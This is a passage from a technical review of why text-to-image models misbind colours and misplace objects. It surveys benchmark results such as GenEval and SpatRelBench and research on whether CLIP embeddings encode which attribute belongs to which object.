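The other common method is to ask a vision-language model questions about the image. Such a model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. For the apple and bowl, the questions might be "Is the apple red?", "Is the bowl blue?" and "Is the apple to the left of the bowl?" In TIFA, an early version of this method from 2023, a language model writes the questions from the prompt, so the method works for any wording and any object.

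T2I-CompBench, also from 2023, and its 2025 successor T2I-CompBench++ are well-known examples. According to *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026), the successor mixes the two methods, checking attribute binding with questions and spatial relations with an object detector.

It makes sense to treat position differently because vision-language models are themselves unreliable at judging where things are. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested this on 117 difficult questions about generated images, many of them about counts, angles and alignments. When a model answered directly, it agreed with the human majority 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the model first marked the relevant objects with boxes or lines and checked the marks, and an ordinary program did the counting or geometry.

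A detector gives exact coordinates but can miss an object in an unfamiliar style, so a correct picture is scored as wrong. A vision-language model recognises a much wider range of things but may score a plausible picture as correct even when the objects are in the wrong places.

### GenEval scores from 2022 to 2026

The table below combines results from three papers. Ghosh and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023. *SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for models from 2024 and 2025, and *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) gives scores for FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a small model from Black Forest Labs.

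| Model | Year | Type | Position | Colour attribution | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | diffusion | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | diffusion | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| IF-XL | 2023 | diffusion | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | diffusion | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | diffusion | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
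| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | diffusion | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| GPT Image 1 | 2025 | closed | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 2025 | closed | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | diffusion | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 2026 | diffusion | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Only results from diffusion models bear directly on the causes discussed here. *Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classes Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image as diffusion models. IF and FLUX.2 also generate images by denoising. The paper puts GPT Image 1 and a later version of Seedream in a separate closed-source group, a label that doesn't indicate how they work. Errors by these closed models show that the problem persists, but they can't be used to explain why diffusion models have it.

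The average score is a poor measure of binding and placement. GPT Image 1 and Seedream 3.0 both average 0.84, but GPT Image 1 scores far higher on position and Seedream 3.0 scores far higher on colour attribution. Stable Diffusion XL failed 85% of the position prompts but still averaged 0.55, because it scored 0.98 on single objects and 0.85 on the colour of one object.

A rough calculation suggests that position words had almost no effect on the images produced by the models of 2022 and 2023. If these words had no effect and each image fit exactly one of the four directions, a quarter of the images containing both objects would be right by chance. Stable Diffusion XL drew both objects in 74% of images in the two-object category, so chance alone would give a score of about 0.19 (0.25 × 0.74), and its actual score was 0.15. IF-XL also drew both objects 74% of the time and scored 0.13. The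 estimate is crude because a diagonal arrangement can satisfy two directions and an overlapping one satisfies none. For FLUX.1-dev, the same calculation gives 0.22, far below its actual score of 0.67.

When IF-XL drew both objects, it also tended to put the first one named on the left, even though the four directions appeared equally often in the prompts.

The same kind of estimate separates binding errors from simpler failures. Stable Diffusion XL gave a single object the right colour in about 87% of the images that contained the object (0.85 / 0.98). If it had coloured two objects independently at that rate, it would have scored about 0.56 on colour attribution (0.74 × 0.87 × 0.87). It scored 0.23, a failure rate of 77%. Missing objects and ordinary colour mistakes would account for about 44 percentage points of that. The other 33, a little over two fifths of the failures, appear only when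 a prompt has two coloured objects. Qwen-Image has no such gap, with an estimate of 0.73 and a score of 0.77. FLUX.2-Klein-9B falls in between, with an estimate of 0.79 and a score of 0.71.

Ghosh and colleagues found that when binding failed, Stable Diffusion 2.1 was much more likely than IF-XL to swap the two objects' colours.

They also ran the test on real images, using CLIP to find the best matches for each prompt in LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images. These matches scored 0.89 for single objects but 0.03 for position and 0.00 for colour attribution. CLIP may have missed better matches, but many of the prompts describe scenes that rarely appear in photographs, such as an orange giraffe beside a white baseball glove. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model depicts unfamiliar combinations, and errors should be rarer in everyday scenes.

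Small differences in the table mean little, because published scores for the same model vary. Wang and colleagues list overall scores of 0.82 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.91 for Qwen-Image, while Zhou and colleagues list 0.76 and 0.87. Developers can also train a model with rewards for passing checks like GenEval's, which raises its score but may not help as much with other prompts.

### Benchmark drift

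GenEval has become less accurate because its detector and colour classifier have stayed the same since 2023 while the images they score have changed. Kamath, Chang and colleagues call this benchmark drift, and in December 2025 they published *GenEval 2: Addressing Benchmark Drift in Text-to-Image Evaluation* as a replacement.

Mun and colleagues give an idea of how large the problem has become. Their system, EPIC, checks a generated image against the prompt, then edits it or generates a new one until it passes or the budget runs out. GenEval marked 227 of EPIC's final images as wrong. Mun and colleagues gave these to GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, which judged that 190 of them, or 83.7%, did satisfy the prompt:

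| Category | Images GenEval marked wrong | Of these, right according to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour attribution | 90 | 75 |
| Colour of one object | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Single object | 3 | 3 |

In several of the cases that Mun and colleagues show, the detector missed an object, such as a baseball bat above a cake. In others, the colour classifier output a similar colour instead of the correct one, such as pink for a red apple.

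If GPT-5.5 was right every time, counting the 75 colour-attribution images as correct would raise EPIC's score on that task, which is based on 400 images, from 77.5% to about 96%. Counting the 32 position images would raise its position score from 91% to 99%. But GPT-5.5 may have made mistakes too, since vision-language models can accept images with misplaced objects. The audit also covered only images that GenEval had rejected, so it couldn't find images that GenEval had wrongly accepted. And since EPIC had already filtered and corrected its images, the share of wrongly rejected images may be smaller for a model that generates each picture once. FLUX.2-Klein-9B's scores of 0.72 and 0.71 are probably too low, but the audit can't be used to estimate by how much.

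GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with between three and ten separate requirements. One of them is "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin". It replaces the detector with Soft-TIFA, a method that puts a question about each requirement to a vision-language model and records the probability $p_k$ that the model gives to the correct answer. There are two ways to combine the $n$ probabilities for a prompt:

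$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k, \qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{n} p_k\Big)^{1/n}.$$

The arithmetic mean, AM, measures how many of the requirements the image meets. The geometric mean, GM, falls sharply if even one requirement fails, so it comes closer to measuring whether the whole picture is right. For the apple and bowl, suppose the probabilities are 0.99 for the apple, 0.98 for the bowl, 0.95 for red, 0.97 for blue and 0.10 for "left of". AM is then 0.80 and GM is 0.62. If the probability for "left of" were 0.01, AM would be 0.78 and GM would be 0.39.

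Mun and colleagues tested two FLUX.2 models in this way, generating one image per prompt. The scores are percentages, and the last column is the geometric mean:

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Positions | Counts | Verbs | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 96.0 | 95.1 | 73.8 | 65.5 | 51.1 | 42.1 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B | 95.8 | 88.9 | 75.1 | 57.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 |

The larger model now rarely gets attributes wrong and does better on them than the smaller model, but it is no better at positions, which still go wrong about a quarter of the time. FLUX.2-dev's score for the whole prompt falls from 73.2 with three requirements to 17.7 with ten. Part of that fall comes from errors in counts and verbs, so it doesn't show that binding or placement in particular gets harder as prompts grow.

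### Long prompts and harder relations

Wang and colleagues built SpatialGenEval to test models on prompts closer to what a demanding user might write. It has 1,230 prompts of about 60 words each. One describes a grey squirrel on the left branch of an oak, dropping an acorn towards a red squirrel at the bottom centre, while an owl looks out from a hole that partly hides it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts and ten multiple-choice questions for each, and people then corrected them.

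The judge is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open vision-language model. It receives the image and the questions but not the prompt, so it can't copy the answers from the text. For each question it chooses among four descriptions and "None", and it answers five times. Wang and colleagues count a question as correct only if the judge picks the right description at least four times. Random guessing gives about 20%. These are some of the results, in per cent:

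| Model | Type | Attributes | Position | Comparison | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | diffusion | 33.7 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 15.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | diffusion | 52.8 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 22.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | diffusion | 73.8 | 50.0 | 28.2 | 28.9 |
| Qwen-Image | diffusion | 77.2 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| GPT Image 1 | closed | 74.1 | 53.3 | 31.4 | 30.2 |
| Nano Banana | closed | 75.3 | 55.5 | 31.8 | 33.5 |
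| Seedream 4.0 | closed | 80.2 | 57.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |

"Comparison" covers statements such as one object being three times taller than another, and "occlusion" means one object partly hides another. Scores can drop below 20% because the judge may answer "None" when a picture is poor, which counts as wrong.

Every model in the table scores higher on attributes than on position. Qwen-Image does as well as Nano Banana, a closed model that Google released in 2025, so the remaining errors are not limited to open diffusion models. The very low scores for comparison and occlusion are less reliable, because the judge must have marked some correct pictures as failures. When five people answered the same questions for 200 images, the judge's balanced accuracy against their answers was 87.0% for objects and attributes but only 73.3% for the group of questions that includes comparison and occlusion.

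SpatRelBench, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in March 2026, has about 2,000 entries and covers more than 1,000 object types. Specialised models score each part. Three of its five categories concern arrangement: complex relations among several objects, the direction an object faces, and depth.

| Model | Type | Complex relations | Orientation | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | diffusion | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
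| FLUX.1-dev | diffusion | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-Image | diffusion | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| GPT Image 1 | closed | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Seedream 3.0 | closed | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

Qwen-Image and GPT Image 1 scored almost the same on GenEval's position prompts (0.76 and 0.75), but GPT Image 1 is clearly ahead on complex relations. FLUX.1-dev falls from 0.67 to 0.23, close to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which it easily beat on GenEval. Evidently, a model that can place one object to the left of another cannot necessarily arrange several.

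Such scenes are still hard to score automatically. Zhou and colleagues had people label 500 images from SpatRelBench as right or wrong. Their scoring system matched 79% of the labels, and a CLIP similarity score matched 68%.

### The newest models

GenOlympiad, from October 2026, tests the most recent image generators. Hu and colleagues used AI to help write 801 prompts, each requiring something that is very hard for current models. One prompt asks for a compass whose needle points towards the setting sun. An image scores zero if it fails any of the initial easy checks, such as whether it contains a compass. The strict score is the percentage of images that pass these checks and meet every hard requirement, while the relaxed score gives partial credit.

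One of the nine categories is spatial and 3D reasoning, with these results:

| Model | Type | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 | closed | 18.4 | 34.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro | closed | 11.2 | 30.7 |
| GPT Image 2 | closed | 10.1 | 24.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | closed | 9.9 | 23.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | closed | 8.1 | 20.9 |
| FLUX.2-dev | diffusion | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | diffusion | 1.6 | 7.4 |

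The category tests skills such as drawing in three-point perspective and unfolding a solid into a flat pattern, so these figures do not mean that GPT Image 2.5 misplaces objects four times out of five. Hu and colleagues warn that their scores do not represent performance on easy prompts. None of the nine categories isolates attribute binding. The categories average 89 prompts each, so a difference of one or two points may reflect only one or two pictures.

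Hu and colleagues also gave the prompts to two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote web pages whose code draws the pictures. Their strict scores for spatial and 3D reasoning were 26.7 and 28.2, higher than any image generator's, although their pictures were less attractive than GPT Image 2.5's. A model that draws with code has to work out where each shape goes before anything appears on the page, whereas a diffusion model has no separate step for fixing the layout.

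## Does a CLIP embedding record which attribute belongs to which object?

Ramesh and colleagues hypothesised that the CLIP embedding caused unCLIP's binding errors. Researchers have since examined other CLIP models that OpenAI released. In simple scenes, the embedding usually does record which colour belongs to which object. However, CLIP's image and text encoders record this information in different ways, so it is lost when CLIP compares a picture with a caption. It may also be hard for a decoder to use.

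### What CLIP's training rewards

CLIP learns from batches of $N$ images and their captions. Let $u_k$ be the embedding of the $k$-th image and $v_k$ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1. Training minimises the contrastive loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau u_k\cdot v_k}}{\sum_j e^{\tau u_k\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{\tau u_k\cdot v_k}}{\sum_j e^{\tau u_j\cdot v_k}}\right],$$

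where $\tau$ is a scale that CLIP also learns. The first fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for image $k$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $k$. The loss approaches zero as these probabilities approach 1.

CLIP therefore only has to distinguish a caption from the others in its batch. If one caption is "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the rest are about dogs, kitchens and trains, CLIP can find the match from a list of the things in each picture. Researchers call a model that works this way a bag-of-words model because it ignores how the words fit together.

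Such a model incurs extra loss only if the same batch also contains "a blue cube and a red sphere" with its own picture. It then can't distinguish the two captions and gives each a probability of about one half, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss for each of the two pairs. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, this raises the average loss by only 2 × 0.69 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0014, and captions that use the same words in a different pairing are rare.

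### Adding and multiplying vectors

A small example shows what a bag-of-words embedding loses. Suppose each word has a vector of two numbers: red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), cube is (2, 1) and sphere is (1, 3). If the embedding of a scene is the sum of its words, then

- a red cube and a blue sphere give (3, 1) + (1, 4) = (4, 5)
- a blue cube and a red sphere give (2, 2) + (2, 3) = (4, 5).

Longer vectors would not help, since a sum is the same in any order. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar geometric proof for CLIP. It assumes that an attribute shifts an object's image embedding only slightly, and that both attributes are equally similar to both objects, as may be the case for red, black, a car and a ball. The whole scene then has the same embedding whichever object has which attribute. The proof applies to real embeddings only to the extent that they fit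 these assumptions.

Multiplying each colour by its shape before adding preserves the pairing. The outer product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a grid:

$$\text{red}\otimes\text{cube}+\text{blue}\otimes\text{sphere}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

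$$\text{blue}\otimes\text{cube}+\text{red}\otimes\text{sphere}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row now holds the shape of the red object and the bottom row the shape of the blue one.

This still doesn't record position. A red cube on a blue cube and a blue cube on a red cube contain the same two objects, so both give red⊗cube + blue⊗cube. Adding a vector for "on top of" to both sums leaves them equal. The embedding needs a term that pairs each object with its position. If top is (1, 0) and bottom is (0, 1), then top⊗cube + bottom⊗sphere differs from top⊗sphere + bottom⊗cube, by the same arithmetic as with the colours.

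In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024) trained three text models that ignore word order. The models combine word vectors by addition, number-by-number multiplication or a related operation called circular convolution. Each model had to choose among five labels for a picture of two objects. If the right label was "cylinder left of cube", the others included "cube left of cylinder" and "cylinder right of cube". A model that ignores order cannot learn whether "left" or "right" fits, so it should choose "left" half the time. It then has to guess between the two labels that contain "cylinder", "left" and "cube", so it should be right 25% of the time. The three models scored between 24.8% and 26.4%.

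### Matching pictures with captions

Lewis and colleagues also tested CLIP itself on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. When a picture contained one object, CLIP chose the right label out of five for 92% to 98% of images, depending on the set of objects. When a picture contained two objects, such as a yellow sphere and a red cube, the labels might be "yellow sphere", "yellow cube", "red sphere" and two other wrong labels. CLIP's accuracy on three sets of two-object pictures was 27%, 7% and 31%.

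CLIP did no better than a model that recognised every colour and shape but not their pairing, which would choose at random among the first three labels and score 33%. In 98% of its errors, one of the two words was right. Training CLIP further on this task raised its accuracy to 87% for the coloured objects in the training set but lowered it to 0.25% for new ones, so it had learned particular combinations instead of a general rule.

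Koishigarina and colleagues argue that labels naming a single object are an unfair test. If a picture shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, "yellow cube" mentions something from each object, so it may match the whole picture better than "yellow sphere" does. They therefore had CLIP choose between two full captions, such as "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube". Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time on CLEVR, a set of rendered geometric shapes, and 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE, a set of rendered coloured animals.

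CLIP did only a little better on photographs. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced 28,748 tests in which a model chooses between the right caption and one with the attributes swapped. For a picture with a crouched cat and an open door, the wrong caption mentions an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly in 62% of the tests, and BLIP, another model that compares pictures with text, did so in 88%. Some of the wrong captions are so odd that a model could reject them without the picture, so 62% may overstate how well CLIP binds attributes.

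Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether CLIP's training task requires binding. They shuffled the words of captions from two standard collections and had models match the captions with their images. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. The same was true when the researchers cut the images into nine tiles and rearranged them. This matching task resembles the one CLIP trains on, so the results support the view that the contrastive loss does little to make CLIP learn binding.

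The type of training loss seems to matter. In *When are Lemons Purple?* (2023), Tang, Yamada and colleagues found that CLIP answers less accurately when an object and an attribute are strongly associated, as with eggplants and purple. This bias was common in models trained with a contrastive loss, but a model trained only to predict text one token at a time showed little or no sign of it.

### Reading the pairing from one embedding

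CLIP may match images to captions poorly because its encoders don't record which attribute belongs to which object, or because they record it in incompatible ways. Suppose the image encoder maps an image of a red cube and a blue sphere to (1, 0.3, 0) and an image of a blue cube and a red sphere to (1, −0.3, 0), while the text encoder maps the corresponding captions to (1, 0, 0.3) and (1, 0, −0.3). Each encoder distinguishes the two scenes, but each image has a dot product of 1 with both captions. If we swap the second and third numbers in each caption vector, the correct matches score 1.09 and the wrong ones 0.91.

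Koishigarina and colleagues found that linear probes can usually recover an object's colour from a CLIP embedding of a scene. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. The researchers trained one probe for each kind of object, so the cube's probe predicted the cube's colour. On test scenes, the probes were right 95% to 99% of the time for images and 99% to 100% for captions.

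Knowing which colours are present already helps with this task, so the researchers also trained encoders to list the colours in a scene without assigning them to objects. Probes on those embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for captions, well below CLIP's results.

As the number of objects in a scene rose from two to ten, the probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% for images but stayed above 80% for captions. In another test, a classifier had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, which requires using color and shape together. Its accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects.

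If CLIP's image and text encoders differ only in how they store which attribute belongs to which object, a simple conversion should let CLIP match captions correctly. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix to convert the text embeddings. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR test scenes and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE.

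They usually included captions with swapped attributes in the training batches. Without those captions, the matrix still reached 95% on CLEVR and 90% on PUG:SPARE, probably because these datasets have so few colours and objects that opposite pairings often land in the same batch. On Yuksekgonul's photographs, a smaller CLIP model scored 63% without a matrix, 64% with one trained on ordinary captions and 69% with one also trained on swapped captions. These results are consistent with CLIP learning to match pairings only when the training batches require it.

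Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much of the pairing an embedding contains. They define binding information as

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O\mid Z),$$

where $O$ lists which coloured shapes are in the scene and $Z$ is the embedding. $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about that list before anyone has the embedding, in bits, and $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The researchers estimated the second term from the errors of trained probes.

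One of their datasets had scenes of 18 objects each, drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape, with 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which colour went with which shape. They first tested DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. Its single summary vector contained 19.4 of those bits, or 48.5%. A linear probe could extract only 5.7 bits, but a probe that also multiplied pairs of the vector's numbers extracted 17.9, so most of this information takes the form of products, as in the ⊗ example. The encoder also produces one vector for each patch of the image, and a probe recovered 92% of the information from the full set of patch vectors. The encoder had therefore computed most of the pairings, but about half of them were missing from the summary vector.

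Huang and colleagues combined CLIP's summary vector with an average of its patch vectors and counted only information beyond a list of the colours and shapes present. They recovered 68% of this information in CLEVR scenes and 46% for colours in photographs. With a version of CLIP that takes larger images, the share recovered in scenes of flat coloured shapes rose from 48% to 56%.

Huang and colleagues caution that being able to recover information from an embedding doesn't mean other software uses it. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) reach a similar conclusion about text in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*. Their results suggest that a model like CLIP can handle combinations of concepts only if a caption can be recovered from its embedding, but that recoverability alone is not enough.

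### Which training data would teach binding?

Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *CLIP Won’t Learn Object-Attribute Binding from Natural Data and Here is Why*, looked for the cause of CLIP's binding failures in its training data. Web captions are too varied for a controlled experiment, so they made pictures from handwritten digits with attributes such as colour, size, rotation and thickness, and captions such as "small yellow 7 and large blue 4". They trained small CLIP models from scratch on different versions of this dataset and tested whether the models scored the right caption higher than one with an attribute swapped. To separate binding from recognition, they counted only pictures in which the model had recognised the attribute on both digits.

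A realistic version of the data copied the properties of 100 captioned web images. Models trained on it scored 50% to 54% on the six attributes tested, where guessing gives 50%. With larger embeddings and batches of 256 instead of 16, models scored 51% to 74%. Models with the same larger setup scored 98% or more on every attribute when trained on the best version of the data.

Four properties made the difference:

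- **Objects in the image.** Binding improved steadily as more of the images contained two objects. With only one object, there is nothing to mix up.
- **Objects in the caption.** Captions have to mention both objects, though for some attributes it was enough if a small share did.
- **Attributes per object.** Captions with too few attributes gave the models little to bind. Above about 3.5 per object, binding got worse again, probably because a plain list of so many words already identifies the picture.
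- **Prominent objects.** People tend to describe whatever stands out most, and this bias may be one of the main obstacles to binding.

A larger batch is more likely to contain two captions that differ only in which attribute goes with which object, but Gurung and colleagues found that neither larger batches nor deliberately added swapped captions produced reliable binding on their own. These results qualify the argument from the loss. If most captions mention only one object, or no attributes, there is little to swap. The experiment used small models and simple pictures, so the effects may differ in size for web photographs.

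### How CLIP stores a coloured object

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, take up the question of why CLIP's two encoders store pairings differently. They separate two abilities. A concept is a single property, such as "red" or "cube", and an object is a combination of concepts, such as "red cube". A model recognises concepts if every concept in the scene scores higher than every absent concept of the same kind. For a red cube and a blue sphere, "red" and "blue" must both beat "green". A model recognises objects if

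$$\min_{o\,\in\,O(s)} \text{score}(s,o) \;>\; \max_{o'\,\notin\,O(s)} \text{score}(s,o'),$$

where $O(s)$ is the set of objects in scene $s$. "Red cube" and "blue sphere" must then both beat "blue cube", "red sphere" and every other absent combination. Binding requires both abilities.

The researchers first tested whether the embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object, $f(x_s) \approx u_{o_1} + u_{o_2}$. They estimated the vector for "red cube" by averaging the embeddings of all scenes with a red cube. They then tried the same with one vector per concept, which amounts to a bag of words. The measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation between embeddings that the sum reproduces. The second figure in each cell comes from using separate averages for objects listed first and second in the scene:

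| Encoder | Sum of objects | Sum of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| CLIP, PUG:SPARE images | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
| Untrained network, PUG:SPARE images | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.34 |

On CLEVR images, the sum of objects reached 0.78 and 0.83. When these sums replaced CLIP's image embeddings, probes still identified the contents of the scene with accuracy of 0.96 to 0.99. On the original embeddings, probes recognised objects with accuracy of 0.88 to 0.99, depending on the dataset and experiment.

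An untrained network with random weights also scored 0.71 on PUG:SPARE. Some of the pairing can apparently be recovered from almost any large set of numbers computed from the picture, so a high probe score doesn't prove that CLIP learned to bind attributes to objects.

A sum of object vectors can record which attribute belongs to which object only if the vector for "red cube" contains something beyond the vectors for "red" and "cube" added together, and CLIP's does. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from PUG:SPARE image embeddings, a probe's accuracy was only 0.05 for concepts but still 0.85 for objects. When they subtracted the object vectors, accuracy for objects fell to 0.01.

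They could also edit a scene by arithmetic. Subtracting "red cube" and adding "green cube" gave an embedding whose nearest neighbour was a real picture of the new scene. This worked every time for CLEVR scenes in which the two objects had nothing in common. When the objects shared a colour or a shape, it worked only 38% of the time, and 10% with a larger CLIP model. The red and blue cubes in the unCLIP paper share a shape, so they may be a harder case than a cube and a sphere.

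To test whether that extra component follows a rule, Uselis and colleagues next trained small neural networks to predict a scene's CLIP embedding from a list of its colours and shapes. They left some coloured objects out of the training data and tested the networks on scenes containing only those objects. The predicted embeddings contained the right concepts more than 80% of the time once training covered over 30% of the objects. But they contained the right objects at most 17% of the time for CLIP's image encoder and 21% for its text encoder. Two other prediction methods did no better.

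The researchers call CLIP's way of combining concepts high-complexity, meaning that no simple rule they tried could predict it. CLIP seems to encode "red cube" and "red sphere" almost as if they were unrelated, each with its own arbitrary component. Two encoders are unlikely to produce the same arbitrary component for a combination that neither was trained on, which would explain why matching fails.

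This result is compatible with the successful probes because the tests differed. The cube's probe could learn to output "red" only from scenes with red cubes, so its test scenes were new arrangements of coloured objects from training. Uselis and colleagues tested coloured objects that their networks had never been trained on.

An embedding model can learn a simpler rule. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch with a contrastive loss, using lists of symbols in place of pictures and captions, and included objects with swapped attributes as wrong answers. With 400 possible objects, the encoders recognised unseen ones accurately after training on about half of the 400. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen ones jumped from below chance to nearly perfect when the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%. The results were similar when one encoder processed simple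 images.

Small networks could easily predict the embeddings of these models, even for unseen objects. Formulas captured the pairing when they multiplied concept vectors as well as adding them, but not when they only added them. The best formula multiplied the vectors of all the concepts in the scene, element by element. If each word had only one vector, that product would be the same however the attributes and objects were paired, so the formula gives "red" one vector for the first object and another for the second. Across about 500 trained models, this formula best fitted those that handled unseen objects best. When applied to CLIP, the formula recovered concepts but almost no objects.

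These results are evidence that a single vector can hold attribute-object pairings, and Uselis and colleagues reject the suggestion that recognising concepts fundamentally conflicts with recognising objects. The problem comes from what CLIP learned from its training data and loss.

### Why did unCLIP's decoder mix up colours?

If CLIP image embeddings usually contain the pairing, it is puzzling that unCLIP's decoder mixed up colours when it rebuilt pictures from them.

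The pairing may be too faint for the decoder to pick up. On PUG:SPARE images, the sum of objects explained 84% of the variation and the sum of concepts 71%, so the part that holds the pairing accounts for only about 13 percentage points. A probe can find even a weak signal because it is trained only for that. The decoder is trained to predict noise in all kinds of pictures, and it can often guess the colours without the pairing, as when an embedding indicates a banana, grass, yellow and green. And if CLIP encodes each coloured object in its own way, the decoder would have to learn those codes one at a time, with few examples of unusual ones.

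Given the CLIP embedding of a picture of an apple labelled "iPod", the decoder still generated apples, which shows that it can use information that CLIP's matching score does not reflect. But apples are common in photographs, so the decoder had many examples from which to learn how CLIP encodes them.

unCLIP also used a different CLIP model from the ones that researchers have probed. Ramesh and colleagues trained a larger image encoder on about 650 million images, with a training method called SAM that greatly reduced the number of independent directions in the embedding. That is why the autoregressive prior needed only 319 of the 1,024 numbers. This model may have recorded less about pairings than the others, but 319 numbers leave ample room for two colours and two shapes. The compression itself can't have caused the mixed-up reconstructions, since they involved no prior. OpenAI never released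 this CLIP model, so outside researchers can't probe it.

The test scenes also differ, since most of the high probe scores come from rendered pictures with two objects and a handful of colours, while unCLIP had to handle pictures of every kind. Uselis and colleagues tried a more natural set of 625 generated product photos, such as a striped mug beside a floral vase. They rebuilt each embedding as a sum of objects and looked for its nearest neighbour, which was the right scene 54% of the time, far above chance (0.16%) but well below the 94% they reached on CLEVR. Together with the 46% that Huang and colleagues measured for colours in photographs, this suggests that embeddings of realistic pictures contain only part of the information about which attributes belong to which objects.

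The most likely of these explanations is that the embedding holds a weak signal that the decoder never learned to use. This fits both the probe results and the reconstructions, but none of these studies tested unCLIP's decoder, so they don't settle the question.

Researchers could use Stable unCLIP, the open implementation, to test whether the errors come from the embedding or the decoder. They could embed a few thousand rendered scenes, use a probe to check which embeddings contain the right pairing, and generate several pictures from each. The errors would come from the decoder if it mixed up colours just as often when the probe was right, and from the embedding if the mistakes occurred mainly where the probe failed. Researchers could also strengthen the pairing by adding more of the right object vectors to an embedding, then check whether the decoder made fewer mistakes.

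## Does generating at 64×64 pixels before upsampling cause these errors?

A 64×64 base image has 4,096 pixels for the whole scene, which might make a model put colours on the wrong objects, or objects in the wrong places. The evidence supports this only for objects that take up a small part of the picture. Ramesh and colleagues blamed the low base resolution only for the lack of detail in unCLIP's complex scenes.

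### How many pixels does an object get?

The table shows what is left of a square object in the base image, depending on how much of the picture's width it fills. The last column is a rough judgment.

| Share of width | Base image | Number of pixels | Final image (1,024 wide) | What the base image can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 32×32 | 1,024 | 512×512 | Colour, position and usually identity |
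| An eighth | 8×8 | 64 | 128×128 | Colour, position and rough shape |
| A twentieth | about 3×3 | about 10 | 51×51 | Colour and position |

It takes very few pixels to show colour and position. A red patch three pixels wide can be visibly to the left of a blue one. In the picture of the two cubes, each cube can have about a thousand pixels, which is more than enough to show which one is red and which is on top.

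Recognising an object takes more pixels than recognising its colour or position. *PixelBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had language models draw icons of 100 concepts as small grids with at most eight colours. A model similar to CLIP then chose a label for each icon from a list of 500. It correctly labelled 87% of the icons by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 16×16 pixels, 92% at 32×32 and 94% at 64×64.

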